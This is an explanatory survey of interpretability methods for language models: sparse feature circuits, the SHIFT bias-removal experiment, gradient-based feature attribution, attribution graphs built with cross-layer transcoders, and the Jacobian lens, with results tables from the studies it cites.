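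"Sparse Feature Circuits" examines one circuit by hand, for sentences like "The athlete that the managers like", where the verb has to agree with "athlete" and ignore "managers". Some features detect whether the main subject is singular or plural, others detect where the relative clause begins, and others carry the number to the end of the clause and promote the matching verb form. A high threshold kept the circuit small enough to read, but the 86 remaining nodes account for only about a fifth of the behaviour (a faithfulness of 0.21).

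### Removing a bias from a classifier

Marks and colleagues also used the circuits in a method called SHIFT. They trained a classifier on Pythia-70M's activations to tell professors from nurses by their biographies. All the professors in the training data were men and all the nurses were women, so the classifier could succeed by detecting gender. The task was to remove its reliance on gender without using any examples of female professors or male nurses.

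Attribution narrowed the SAEs' features to a circuit of 67. Marks and colleagues inspected each one by looking at the texts that activated it most and the words whose probabilities changed most when it was removed. They judged 55 of the 67 irrelevant to the profession and set them to zero. This table gives accuracy on a test set with equal numbers of all four groups. Gender accuracy should be close to 50%, which is chance level.

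| Method | Profession | Gender | Worst of the four groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original classifier | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
| Remove 55 neurons chosen with balanced data | 75.5% | 73.2% | 41.5% |
| Remove 55 features chosen with balanced data | 88.5% | 54.3% | 62.9% |
| Remove the 55 features judged irrelevant | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
| The same, then retrain on the biased data | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |
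| Train on balanced data from the start | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% |

In this experiment, attribution made the list short enough to read, the SAE made its entries interpretable, and people decided which ones should not matter. Marks and colleagues wanted to do the same with neurons but gave up because they could interpret almost none of them. The neuron version in the table instead selects neurons using balanced data, which SHIFT does not use, and it still does worse. However, if a behaviour involves many more neurons than features, removing 55 of each may not be a fair comparison.

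The people who judged the features had also designed the experiment, so they knew gender was the unwanted signal. The test doesn't show how well SHIFT would find a bias nobody suspected.

Later researchers improved the dictionary and moved to larger models. *Decoding Dark Matter* (2024) repeated SHIFT with SAEs specialised for rare concepts, which raised worst-group accuracy before retraining from 76.0% to 88.5%. After retraining, the difference almost disappeared (89.5% compared with 89.0%). The specialised SAEs also captured some of what the earlier SAE had left in the error terms. *Scaling Sparse Feature Circuit Finding to Gemma 9B* applied the circuit method to a model more than 100 times the size of Pythia-70M.

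### Active features and influential features

Researchers still commonly chose features by activation alone. *Beyond Input Activations* (Shu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) tested this practice against GradSAE, a gradient-based method that uses an existing autoencoder. GradSAE scores each feature by averaging its gradient times its activation over the prompt's tokens, while the baseline averages only the activation.

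They used SQuAD, a dataset of questions about short passages, and kept only questions that Gemma 2 9B Instruct answered correctly. They then set the top K features to zero and counted how many answers still matched exactly:

| Features removed | Chosen by activation | Chosen by GradSAE |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.8% | 80.5% |
| 10 | 91.8% | 51.2% |
| 20 | 85.5% | 39.5% |
| 30 | 75.4% | 37.8% |

Shu and colleagues passed only the SAE's reconstruction to later layers and left out the error term. This omission can't explain the falls in accuracy, because removing the lowest-scoring features the same way left at least 98% of the answers correct.

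Their steering results are much weaker. They replaced the top features for one question with those for another question about the same passage, and checked whether the model answered the other question instead. With ten features, this worked 8.0% of the time for GradSAE and 4.6% for the baseline. With one feature, the two methods performed almost equally. The gradient was good at finding features that an answer depended on, but inserting those features was rarely enough to produce that answer.

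In *From Isolation to Entanglement*, Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025) studied what else changes when someone steers a model with a feature. They generated sentences with known voice, tense, sentiment and subject area, and trained several kinds of SAE on activations from Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B. For each concept, they found the feature whose activation correlated best with it and set that feature to five times its maximum activation. They used a probe on the last layer to measure how much each concept changed.

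Most features responded to only one concept by the usual correlational measures, but steering with them usually changed several. Mueller and colleagues divided the effect on the intended concept by the sum of the effects on the others. The average ratio was between 0.25 and 0.84, depending on the model and the SAE, so the side effects together were typically larger than the intended effect. Steering with two features at once had almost exactly the sum of their separate effects, so interactions between features don't explain the side effects.

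Choosing the features by gradient times activation instead generally made the steering effects much larger, but slightly less selective. Part of the increase follows from the design, because the gradient came from a probe for the concept and a similar probe measured the result. The score also rewards a large effect on the target and doesn't penalise effects on anything else, so a researcher who needs precise steering has to measure the side effects separately.

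### Why a correlation can't predict an intervention

*What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (Guo, Li and Chen, 2026) explains why a feature's activity doesn't always reflect its influence. Suppose two features' activations equal each other and M on every natural prompt. A model that computes M from only the first activation would fit this data as well as one that uses only the second. Steering along the first feature would change M in the first model but not in the second, yet any statistic based on natural prompts would be the same for both. The gradients would differ because they depend on how each model computes M.

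Guo and colleagues compare two predictions of what an intervention will do. One comes from a linear probe, which fits a straight line to M as a function of how far the activation at the final position points along a feature's direction. The other is the attribution, the average over prompts of the gradient times the change that the intervention makes. They prove that the difference between the predictions is exactly

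probe's prediction − attribution = Stein residual + omitted-variable term − edit-gradient covariance

The Stein residual comes from curvature. If M is 0 when a feature is off and 6 when its activation is 2, a probe fits a slope of 3. But if M changes only in the middle of that range and is flat at both ends, the gradient is zero on every prompt, so the Stein residual per unit of steering is 3. The probe would correctly predict the effect of switching the feature fully on, while the gradient would predict no effect, as it did with saturated attention. A large residual therefore doesn't always mean that the probe is wrong about a large intervention.

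The omitted-variable term arises when the probe's feature correlates with something that the intervention doesn't change. In the example of the two equal activations, suppose the model uses only the second. A probe on the first has a slope of 1, but steering along the first has no effect, so this term accounts for the whole gap of 1. The term also arises when an intervention changes token positions that the probe doesn't read.

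The edit-gradient covariance matters when the size of the intervention varies between prompts, as it does when a feature is set to zero. Suppose a feature has an activation of 4 on half the prompts, where the slope of M is 0, and an activation of 0 on the other half, where the slope is 2. Removing the feature changes its activation by −2 on average, and the average slope is 1, so multiplying the averages gives an estimated effect of −2. But the first-order effect is 0 on every prompt, because either the slope or the change in activation is 0. The covariance is the difference, 2. It is always zero for steering, since every prompt gets the same change.

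### How large the gap is

Guo and colleagues measured the gap on held-out prompts in four models, using tasks such as factual recall, arithmetic and indirect object identification. They selected the features with the largest probe coefficients, which are the slopes of the fitted lines, and divided each coefficient by the measured effect of a small steering step. They also removed features one at a time and checked whether each method predicted the direction of the change.

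| Model | Median coefficient ÷ steering effect | Right direction, gradient | Right direction, probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | about 130 | 92% | 21% |
| Gemma-2-2B | about 270 | 91% | 22% |
| Gemma-2-9B | about 400 | 93% | 17% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | about 300 | 97% | 35% |

Selecting the largest coefficients makes the first column look worse, but coefficients were still typically 20 to 40 times the attributions for features that Guo and colleagues selected with FDFI, a statistical measure of feature importance. The probes also had little data, because Guo and colleagues analysed prompts in groups of at most eleven. However, they report that checks for sampling noise support the same conclusion.

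The probe's direction scores are below 50% partly because a prediction of zero counted as wrong. A probe that reads only the final position predicts no change for a feature that never fires there. In GPT-2 and the two Gemma models, about a third of the FDFI-selected features had a noticeable attribution but a predicted change of roughly zero, nearly always for this reason.

Attribution almost perfectly matched the effects of small steering steps, as expected, because a gradient is the limit of such steps. When Guo and colleagues moved the activation by as much as a feature's maximum observed activation, attribution still predicted the direction of the effect correctly for nearly all features. At five times that distance, the measured effect differed from the attribution by more than half for most features. Mueller and colleagues steered at five times the maximum, and Templeton and colleagues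 typically tried values up to ten times the maximum. Attribution is thus least reliable at strengths that researchers often use for steering, although it can still help them choose which features to steer with.

Guo and colleagues also tested that choice in 28 combinations of model and task. When they steered features by one maximum activation, attribution had ranked the feature with the largest effect first in 16 combinations, FDFI in three and the probe coefficient in one. They also removed sets of up to ten features together and measured the effect on held-out prompts. Sets chosen by attribution had larger effects than sets chosen by correlation or probe coefficient in every model and task, and larger effects than sets chosen by FDFI in three of the four models.

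### Missing, split and badly labelled features

Attribution can only score the variables it is given, and *Steering LLMs?* (2026) notes that an SAE's features are not guaranteed to be complete. If a concept has no feature of its own, attribution assigns its effect to the error term or to related features. A high score for the error term shows that something is missing, but not what. Enlarging the SAE doesn't reliably fill the gaps. About 65% of the features in Templeton and colleagues' largest SAE never became active in a sample of 10 million tokens.

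An SAE can also split one concept among several features. Mueller and colleagues generally needed about ten features to recover a concept well, even for concepts as simple as tense. Each feature may then get a modest score, so a cutoff can exclude them all. Adding their scores would give the estimated total effect, but attribution doesn't identify which features represent the same concept.

Like redundant edges, some features can replace one another. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026), in *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, found three such features with nearly perpendicular directions. Suppressing any one of them left the model's answers on unrelated tasks intact, but suppressing all three at the same strength reduced the answers to placeholder text. Ranking features by their individual effects would therefore put all three near the bottom.

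A wrong label is harder to notice, because the calculation never uses the label. Researchers usually name a feature after the texts that activate it most. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen examined features labelled this way as an AI's disclaimers about itself. Steering with them also produced a contemplative voice in Qwen3-1.7B and a collective "we" in Gemma-2-2B, so the label was a better description of when the features were active than of their effects. Marks and colleagues partly guarded against this problem by also checking which words each feature made more or less likely. But *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (2026) cites evidence that steering effects vary between inputs and sometimes oppose the intended direction, so a label based on a feature's effects in one context may be wrong in another.

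## How do attribution graphs trace a chain of intermediate steps?

Attribution graphs show how features connect, which Templeton and colleagues' single-layer analysis of the answer "Sacramento" did not. In *Circuit Tracing* (2025), Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic build these graphs by training a second, more readable network to stand in for the model's MLP layers. They then hold parts of the computation constant on one prompt so that features affect each other linearly. This lets a gradient give the exact effect of each feature on each later one, but only inside this modified copy of the model.

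### Replacing the MLP layers

SAE features describe an activation but don't show how the model computed it. A transcoder instead takes an MLP layer's input and learns to reproduce the layer's output with a few active features. Each feature reads from one direction in the residual stream and writes to another.

Ameisen and colleagues use cross-layer transcoders. Each feature reads from the stream at one layer and can write to the MLP output of that layer and every later one. If x_ℓ is the residual stream at layer ℓ, then

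a_ℓ = JumpReLU(E_ℓ x_ℓ)

ŷ_ℓ = D_{1→ℓ} a_1 + D_{2→ℓ} a_2 + … + D_{ℓ→ℓ} a_ℓ

Here a_ℓ holds the activations of the features that read at layer ℓ, ŷ_ℓ is the reconstructed MLP output, the E matrices hold the reading directions, and the D matrices hold the writing directions. JumpReLU sets values below a threshold to zero and leaves the rest unchanged. As with an SAE, training minimises the reconstruction error plus a penalty that keeps most features off.

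Letting features write to many layers shortens the paths in the graph. For the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", a graph built with an ordinary transcoder for each layer had a path through seven Copenhagen features in a row. The graph built with a cross-layer transcoder had Copenhagen features only in layer 1.

The team trained cross-layer transcoders with up to 10 million features for a small 18-layer research model, and up to 30 million for Claude 3.5 Haiku, Anthropic's lightweight production model at the time. The largest had reconstruction errors of about 11.5% and 21.7%, respectively. With its MLP layers replaced by the transcoder, the small model's most likely next token matched the original's on 50% of test prompts. The test left out prompts where the original model was more than 80% confident, so easy cases didn't inflate the result. Because the replacement model disagrees with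 the original on half of these prompts, it can't explain the original's answers without a correction.

### Freezing the computation on one prompt

The correction applies to one prompt at a time. Ameisen and colleagues run the original model on the prompt and store its activations, then build what they call a local replacement model:

1. Replace each MLP layer with the transcoder's features.
2. At every layer and position, add back the difference between the real MLP output and the reconstruction, as a constant. These constants are the error nodes.
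3. Hold the attention weights and the divisors in layer normalisation at their stored values.

On this prompt, the resulting model has exactly the same activations and logits as the original. This match isn't evidence of the transcoder's quality, because the error nodes correct the transcoder's errors, however large they are.

The third step is what makes the gradient exact. Golden (2025), in *Large Language Models are Locally Linear Mappings*, explains the idea with Swish, an activation function used in many recent models:

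Swish(x) = x · sigmoid(x)

At x = 2, the sigmoid is 0.88, so the output is 2 × 0.88 = 1.76. The ordinary derivative is 1.09, and multiplying it by x gives 2.18, which is too high. The derivative includes the change in the sigmoid as x changes, so it describes the effect of a small step away from 2 rather than how the output at 2 was produced. Treating the sigmoid as the constant 0.88 gives a straight line through zero with slope 0.88, and multiplying that slope by x gives the correct output of 1.76. RelP makes the same substitution when it uses the ratio of output to input as the slope.

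Golden applied this to whole models by stopping the gradient at the nonlinear parts of the normalisation, activation functions and attention. This changes the backward pass but not the model's output. He then multiplied the resulting matrices of derivatives by the input embeddings, added the products and compared the sum with the model's final output vector. In Llama 3, Qwen 3 and Gemma 3 models, the relative error was about one part in a million with 32-bit arithmetic. The ordinary derivatives didn't reproduce the output.

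The linear map holds only for the input that produced it. In the Swish example, the frozen slope predicts 2.64 at x = 3, but the true value is 2.86. The frozen slope is also less accurate than the ordinary derivative for small changes. Raising x from 2 to 2.1 raises the output by 0.109, as the ordinary derivative predicts, while the frozen slope predicts 0.088. Freezing gives an exact breakdown of the output on one prompt, but it predicts the effects of changes less accurately.

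### The effect of one feature on another

Golden's map for a whole model runs straight from the input tokens to the output, so it contains no intermediate steps. An attribution graph breaks the computation at every active feature. Its other nodes are the prompt's tokens, the error nodes and the most likely output tokens. The edge from a source feature s to a target feature t is

A(s → t) = a_s · w(s → t)

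w(s → t) = Σ_ℓ d_{s,ℓ} · J_ℓ e_t

Here a_s is the activation of s, d_{s,ℓ} is the direction it writes at layer ℓ, and e_t is the direction that t reads. The matrix J_ℓ comes from a backward pass that starts at t and stops the gradient at MLP outputs, attention weights and normalisation divisors. The gradient still flows through the residual stream and the values that attention heads move between positions. The sum covers the layers between s and t.

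Suppose a feature with an activation of 3 writes to the stream at one position, and a head gives that position an attention weight of 0.5. The head turns each unit of the feature into 2 units along the target's reading direction, and normalisation divides by 1.5. The weight w is 0.5 × 2 / 1.5, or about 0.67, and the edge is 3 × 0.67 = 2. Doubling the source's activation in the frozen model doubles the edge to 4. This result has none of attribution patching's approximation error, because the path only adds numbers and multiplies them by constants. In the real model, doubling the source might also raise the attention weight to 0.8, which would make the contribution 6.4.

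The edges into a feature add up to its input before JumpReLU is applied. Each edge stops there because JumpReLU is the only nonlinearity left in the frozen model. An indirect effect, such as "Dallas" affecting the answer through "Texas", is therefore a path of several edges.

Each target node needs its own backward pass, so a full graph takes far more compute than attribution patching, which needs only a single backward pass. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) uses the same algorithm but limits attribution to the 7,500 most influential feature nodes, because larger graphs are hard to fit in memory.

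### Adding up paths and pruning the graph

Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges. To decide which nodes to keep, Ameisen and colleagues estimate how much each one influences the output along all paths. They take the absolute value of every edge and rescale the edges entering each node so that they sum to 1. The strength of a path is the product of its rescaled edges, and a node's influence is the sum over all its paths. If the matrix A holds the rescaled edges, then A² covers paths of two edges, A³ paths of three, and so on, which gives

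B = A + A² + A³ + … = (I − A)⁻¹ − I

where I is the identity matrix.

Suppose the nodes "Dallas", "state" and "Texas" lead to the output "Austin", with invented edge weights. "Dallas" and "state" each have an edge of weight 2 to "Texas", and "Texas" has an edge of weight 3 to "Austin". "Dallas" also has a direct edge of weight 1 to "Austin".

| Node | Paths to "Austin" after rescaling | Influence | Share of total |
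|---|---|---|---|
| Texas | 0.75 | 0.75 | 43% |
| Dallas | 0.25 direct, plus 0.5 × 0.75 through Texas | 0.625 | 36% |
| state | 0.5 × 0.75 through Texas | 0.375 | 21% |

The default setting keeps the top nodes as long as their shares sum to no more than 80%. "Texas" and "Dallas" together reach 79%, so both stay and "state" is removed, even though it supplied half the input to "Texas". A second round then removes weak edges between the remaining nodes. Because influence is calculated from absolute values, an edge of −3 counts as much as an edge of +3.

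Pruning typically reduces the number of nodes by a factor of about 10 and the number of edges by a factor of about 500. A completeness score measures how much of the input to the important nodes still comes from nodes in the graph, counting pruned nodes as errors. For one prompt about an acronym, a pruning threshold of 95% left 236 nodes and a completeness score of 0.87. The default threshold of 80% left 55 nodes and a score of 0.70, and 70% left 27 nodes and a score of 0.58.

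### From Dallas to Texas to Austin

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku. One prompt was "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which the model completes with "Austin". The model could reach this answer in two steps, from Dallas to Texas and then from Texas to its capital, or through a memorised association between Dallas and Austin.

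The graph contained both a path through Texas and a shortcut that bypassed it. Features for Dallas, with some help from features for "state", activated several features related to Texas in general rather than to Dallas or Austin. In parallel, features for the word "capital" activated "say a capital" features, which promote the names of capitals. The Texas and "say a capital" features then raised the logit of "Austin", both directly and through "say Austin" features, which promote that word. The shortcut ran from the Dallas features to the "say Austin" features.

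Lindsey and colleagues tested this account on the real model by setting groups of features to −2 times their original activation. Suppressing the Dallas features weakened the Texas and "say Austin" features but hardly affected "say a capital". The model then answered with other state capitals, mainly Albany (34%) and Sacramento (33%). When they suppressed "say a capital", the model gave answers that weren't capitals.

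They then replaced the intermediate step. They ran a matching prompt about Oakland to find features for California, suppressed the Texas features in the Dallas prompt, and activated the California ones. The model answered "Sacramento". Similar swaps worked for other places, with these results in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*:

| Features that replaced Texas | Strength | Answer | Probability |
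|---|---|---|---|
| None (original prompt) | – | Austin | 98% |
| California | 2× | Sacramento | 97% |
| Georgia | 2× | Atlanta | 78% |
| British Columbia | 8× | Victoria | 92% |
| China | 8× | Beijing | 66% |
| Byzantine Empire | 8× | Constantinople | 93% |

These swaps are good evidence for the second step. The prompt still mentioned Dallas, and a memorised link from Dallas to Austin can't produce "Constantinople". Later layers must be able to take a place from the swapped features and find its capital.

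The swaps don't measure how much the shortcut contributes. Setting the Texas features to −2 times their activation removes them and also pushes against "Austin", which could cancel the shortcut's contribution. Setting them to zero would be a better test of whether the shortcut alone can produce the answer. Ameisen and colleagues say they often need negative multiples to change an answer meaningfully, and suspect their features capture only part of each mechanism.

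The same approach can trace a step the model takes several words in advance. Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", Haiku wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before Haiku began the second line. Suppressing the "rabbit" features there raised the probability of "habit" as the last word from 19% to 95%. Lindsey and colleagues also suppressed both words and inserted a feature for "green", but this worked only at the line break. They found planned words in about half of the poems they examined.

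### How often the graphs are useful

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that attribution graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They say the figure is hard to determine precisely, and it depends on their own judgement of what counts as satisfying. The published cases are the successes, and even in these they say they can explain only a small fraction of what the model does on the prompt. The Dallas example therefore shows that Haiku can reason in two steps within a single forward pass, but not how often it does.

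### Unexplained attention

The most serious gap in attribution graphs comes from freezing the attention weights. A graph can show that information moved from one position to another, but not why an attention head attended to the source position. In the "Mary and John" task, a graph could show "Mary" reaching the final position, but it would leave out the effect of the S-Inhibition Heads, which change where the Name Movers attend.

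Ameisen and colleagues give a similar example, in which a text mentions "Aunt Sally" and later breaks off after "Aunt". Haiku's graph has edges from the earlier "Sally" to the prediction "Sally", but it omits the interesting step, in which an attention head finds the word that followed "Aunt" last time. The graph for a multiple-choice question about the year World War II ended has a similar gap. It traces the answer "B" to a feature active after the option "(B)", but doesn't show how the model identified 1945 as the right year. The team says its graphs are "essentially useless" in many such cases.

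The researchers responded by choosing case studies where attention wasn't central and suggesting a way to extend the method. An attention score is the dot product of a query and a key, each of which is approximately a sum of contributions from features. The score therefore splits into terms for pairs of features, one from each position. The number of pairs makes this difficult. If 200 features are active at each position, one head has 40,000 pairs for a single attention score. Several heads may also perform a function jointly, so explaining one head at a time could mislead.

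*Circuit Insights* (2025) measures how much an earlier token contributed to a feature through one attention head. This identifies the head that carried the information, but it still treats the attention score as a constant. *CLT-Forge* (2026), a paper on a software library for cross-layer transcoders, cites a follow-up on the subject, *Tracing attention computation through feature interactions*, from the same series as *Circuit Tracing*.

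### Error nodes and missing features

Error nodes have outgoing edges but no incoming ones, so a path traced back from the output ends if it reaches one. For the prompt "Examiner interviews are available via", which the small model completes with "telephone", paths from the prompt's tokens carried 61% of the total influence on the output, and paths from error nodes carried the other 39%. With a separate transcoder for each layer, the tokens' share was 37%.

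Errors can hide the whole mechanism when the text is unusual. Ameisen and colleagues asked Haiku for malware in a prompt with scrambled spelling and capitalization, and the model refused. Nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the graph couldn't show what had triggered the refusal. Larger transcoders reduce the problem, but with diminishing returns. The team argues that error nodes at least show where the graph's explanation is incomplete.

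Attribution graphs omit inactive features, even when their inactivity explains the output. In Haiku, features for familiar people suppress features that would otherwise lead the model to say it can't answer. The team found this by comparing a prompt about Michael Jordan with one about an invented "Michael Batkin" and focusing on features active in at least one of them. This method works if researchers already suspect which contrast matters.

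### Whether the copy works like the original

A transcoder can reproduce a layer's output using a different mechanism from the model's, and the short graph for the Copenhagen prompt may be an example. The longer graph contained Copenhagen and Denmark features that reinforced each other from layer to layer, and the short, cross-layer graph can't represent this loop. If the loop exists in the real model, the short graph is wrong about the mechanism.

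Ameisen and colleagues treat each graph as a hypothesis and test it by changing features in the original model. Over 20 prompts, one feature's influence on another in the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the measured effect of removing the first feature. Some of this agreement is probably built in, because the team keeps attention weights fixed during these interventions, which nearly guarantees that direct effects match the graph. Effects that pass through further features are a more informative test, especially effects on the model's answer.

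A broader comparison applied the same disturbance to the original model and the frozen copy, again with attention fixed in both. One layer later, the two responses pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 means identical directions. The responses differed considerably more after further layers, especially in size. These differences matter for long chains because each step depends on the ones before it.

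The graphs also predict the general effect of a change more reliably than the exact result. For 36 + 59, Haiku's graph contains one path for the last digit and others for the approximate size of the sum. When Ameisen and colleagues suppressed the features for a number ending in 6, the answer changed from 95 to 98, as if the model had added 9 and 9 to get the last digit. Suppressing the features for a number ending in 9 should then have given 92, from 6 and 6, but the model answered 91. The team concludes that its circuits may be accurate only at a coarse level, and hopes to train future transcoders directly to respond to changes as the original model does.

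### Grouping features by hand

The simplified diagram of the Dallas example has six main groups of features, but the full graph has many more nodes. Researchers label the features and combine similar ones into "supernodes". No single Texas feature represents Texas as a whole, but Lindsey and colleagues grouped these features because together they seemed to do so on this prompt.

Features have to be grouped because they are often narrower than the concepts people care about. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during" and found no feature active on all twelve. They tried to group features automatically, but no method covered all the cases they needed. They concede that grouping by hand is slow and probably loses information. Lindsey and colleagues fixed their labels and groups before measuring the effects of interventions, to avoid choosing groups that fit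 the results.

The LessWrong post *automated circuit interpretation via probe prompting* cites an estimate that an experienced person needs about two hours to analyse one prompt. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) automates the grouping of features into supernodes. Its pipeline first keeps the smallest set of features that accounts for 95% of the influence, typically 200 to 700 out of 600 to 5,000, and then groups them. To check that a supernode's meaning matters, it compares interventions on the supernode with interventions on random features from outside all the supernodes, matched for the number of features in each layer. This control is stricter than checking only whether the supernode has an effect, since a large enough change to almost any set of features could alter the answer.

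### Open tools and other models

Researchers outside Anthropic can now build these graphs for open models using an open-source library that Anthropic released, *circuit-tracer* on PyPI. Two Anthropic research fellows, Michael Hanna and Mateusz Piotrowski, developed it. The library computes a graph from existing transcoders, displays it for labelling, and lets users change features to test the graph. Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues brought together researchers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, EleutherAI, Goodfire and Decode to replicate and extend the method.

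Training the transcoders takes the most compute. Ameisen and colleagues estimate about 210 hours on one H100, a data-centre GPU, for 2 million features on the 2-billion-parameter version of Gemma 2, and about 3,844 hours for 5 million features on the 9-billion version. They add that the same procedure can use ordinary transcoders or even MLP neurons instead of cross-layer features, though both did worse in their comparisons.

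The method has also spread beyond English text. *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders* (2025) uses the open library to study how models handle different languages, and *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) extends the graphs to models that process images. Both treat attention patterns as constants, so their graphs, like the originals, don't show how the model computes those patterns.

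## What do gradients averaged over many contexts show?

An attribution graph explains one answer on one prompt, and researchers have to label its features before they can read it. The Jacobian lens (J-lens) instead averages gradients over many unrelated texts. For any activation, it gives a ranked list of words that the activation tends to make the model say, either immediately or later in the text. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, 2026) introduced the method and tested it mainly on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5.

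### From an average gradient to a list of words

A small change to the residual stream at layer ℓ and position t changes the final-layer stream at that position and at every later position t′. The Jacobian is the matrix of derivatives that relates the two, with one entry for each pair of an earlier and a later number. The lens averages these matrices:

J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t over all positions t, all t′ ≥ t and all prompts

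Gurnee and colleagues used 1,000 prompts of 128 tokens each, sampled from text similar to the model's training data. This gives one matrix per layer, which stands in for all the layers after it. To read an activation h, they multiply it by J_ℓ, then apply the model's own final normalisation and its unembedding matrix W_U, which turns the stream into logits:

lens(h) = softmax(W_U · norm(J_ℓ h))

Computing J_ℓ takes one backward pass per prompt for every entry of the residual stream, but this only has to be done once per model. Each readout then takes one matrix multiplication per layer.

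Each row of W_U J_ℓ corresponds to one token and is called that token's J-lens vector. Apart from the normalisation, this vector is the average gradient of the token's logit, and its dot product with h is the token's score. The score is therefore gradient times activation, except that the gradient is averaged over other texts.

With averaging, the score measures a direction's average effect across contexts rather than its effect on one prompt. Suppose direction A raises the logit of "Texas" by 1 in every context, while direction B raises the logit of "Austin" by 5 in one context out of 100 and does nothing in the rest. On a prompt where B has an effect, attribution gives it five times the effect of A. In the average, A still has an effect of 1, but B's effect falls to 0.05. Effects with opposite signs in different contexts also cancel. So if "Texas" ranks high in the lens, the activation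 generally makes the model more likely to output "Texas". Testing whether Texas contributed to the answer on a particular prompt requires attribution on that prompt or an intervention.

### The logit lens and the tuned lens

Two older methods also turn activations into lists of words. The logit lens applies the unembedding directly to an intermediate layer, which amounts to replacing J_ℓ with the identity matrix. It assumes that every layer represents words in the same directions as the final layer, which is roughly true only in late layers. The tuned lens trains a linear map and a constant for each layer to predict the model's final output. Its training rewards using any early clue about the answer, even if the model has not computed the answer yet.

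The difference shows on a prompt that the model answers with "red" after identifying Mars as the subject. From shallow to deep layers, the J-lens gives "color", then "Mars", then "red". The logit lens also finds "Mars" and "red", but gives meaningless fragments before layer 58 (layers are numbered from 0 to 100 by depth). The tuned lens gives "red" from layer 38 onwards and mostly misses the intermediate steps.

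Gurnee and colleagues compared the three lenses on six sets of prompts with known intermediate concepts. The J-lens found the concepts most reliably on all six, though its lead over the logit lens was modest on two of them. On multi-step factual prompts, removing the J-lens's direction for the concept changed the model's output about twice as much as removing the other lenses' directions. The J-lens was the worst of the three at predicting the next token. Gurnee and colleagues consider this an advantage, because a good prediction of the output can hide the steps that lead to it.

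### The J-space and swapping concepts

The vocabulary contains more tokens than the residual stream has dimensions, so some combination of J-lens vectors can reproduce almost any activation. To isolate the part of an activation that a few of these vectors can describe, Gurnee and colleagues define the J-space as all sums of at most k J-lens vectors with no negative weights, where k is usually 25 or less. The J-space part of an activation is the closest such sum, and the remainder is what is left after subtracting it.

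In the middle layers, a typical activation had about 25 J-lens vectors active above chance level. Together they explained at most 10% of the activation's variance beyond what random vectors explained. These 25 vectors represent fewer than 25 separate ideas. When the model read a list of unrelated words, only about six of the words were in the readout at any time. When the words came from one category, nearly all 80 words on the list, including ones the model hadn't read yet, appeared in the readout after it had read the first few.

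To swap one concept for another, Gurnee and colleagues exchange the activation's coordinates along two J-lens vectors. If v_s is the vector of the original word, v_t is that of its replacement, and V is the matrix with these two columns, then

c = V⁺h

h′ = h + V(c_swapped − c)

V⁺ is the pseudoinverse of V, which accounts for any overlap between the two vectors. If the coordinates are 4 for "Soccer" and 1 for "Rugby", the swap subtracts 3 times the "Soccer" vector and adds 3 times the "Rugby" vector. The rest of the activation stays the same.

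### Which part of a concept affects the model's answer?

In one experiment, Gurnee and colleagues told the model to think of an item from a category, such as a sport, and then name it. "Soccer" appeared in the lens just before the model answered "Soccer". When they swapped "Soccer" for "Rugby", the model answered "Rugby".

They then tested whether other directions that encode the same concept would work equally well. For each concept, they recorded the activation just before the model answered "Tell me about {concept}" and subtracted the average for 100 other concepts. They split the resulting concept vector into its J-space part, which accounted for a median of only 6–7% of the variance, and the remainder. Swapping along the J-space part put the new word among the model's top five outputs in 59% of trials, compared with 5% for the remainder and 88% for pure J-lens vectors.

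All the changes in this comparison were the same size, but in the original concept vectors the remainder is nearly four times as long as the J-space part. The comparison therefore understates how much of the remainder is normally present. Gurnee and colleagues partly addressed this concern in a related experiment, in which they injected a concept while the model read a prompt, then asked whether it had noticed an implanted thought. Injecting the remainder led to few correct reports, even at several times the strength of the J-space part.

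A more basic objection is that the result follows from how Gurnee and colleagues built the lens. The J-lens vector for "Rugby" is the direction that raises the logit of "Rugby" on average, so we would expect adding it to make the model say "Rugby". The split between 59% and 5% is also partly built in, because the J-space part contains whatever points in directions that raise the logits of words. Gurnee and colleagues concede that "by construction" the readouts should have some relationship to what the model says. Cases where the model never says the swapped word are better evidence.

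### Silent intermediate steps

The prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is" requires the model to identify a spider without naming it. "Spider" appeared in the lens at intermediate layers, and swapping it for "ant" changed the answer from 8 to 6. Gurnee and colleagues repeated this on 50 two-step factual prompts, using random replacements from the same category. The answer changed to match the replacement on 54% of prompts in Claude Haiku 4.5 and on 70% in both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

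The "spider" vector might already contain some of the answer "8", in which case the swap would bypass the second step. To check this, they also swapped the answers directly and compared the layers at which each swap worked. The intermediate swap took effect a median of about 17% earlier, which suggests later layers used the new animal to compute a new answer.

The researchers also built vectors for the intermediate concepts without the lens, by averaging activations over different prompts that implied the same concept. The J-space part of these vectors accounted for 10–15% of their variance. The next table compares the swaps with those in the naming experiment. In the last row, they kept the concept's J-space coordinates at their original values, so the rest of the vector couldn't have an effect by changing those coordinates in later layers.

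| What they swapped | Named item: new word in top five | Two-step prompt: new answer ranked first |
|---|---|---|
| J-lens vectors | 88% | 60% |
| J-space part | 59% | 61% |
| Remainder | 5% | 28% |
| Remainder, J-space held fixed | 0% | 6% |

The remainder did much better on two-step prompts than on the naming task, so it can affect reasoning. But most of its influence later passed through the J-space.

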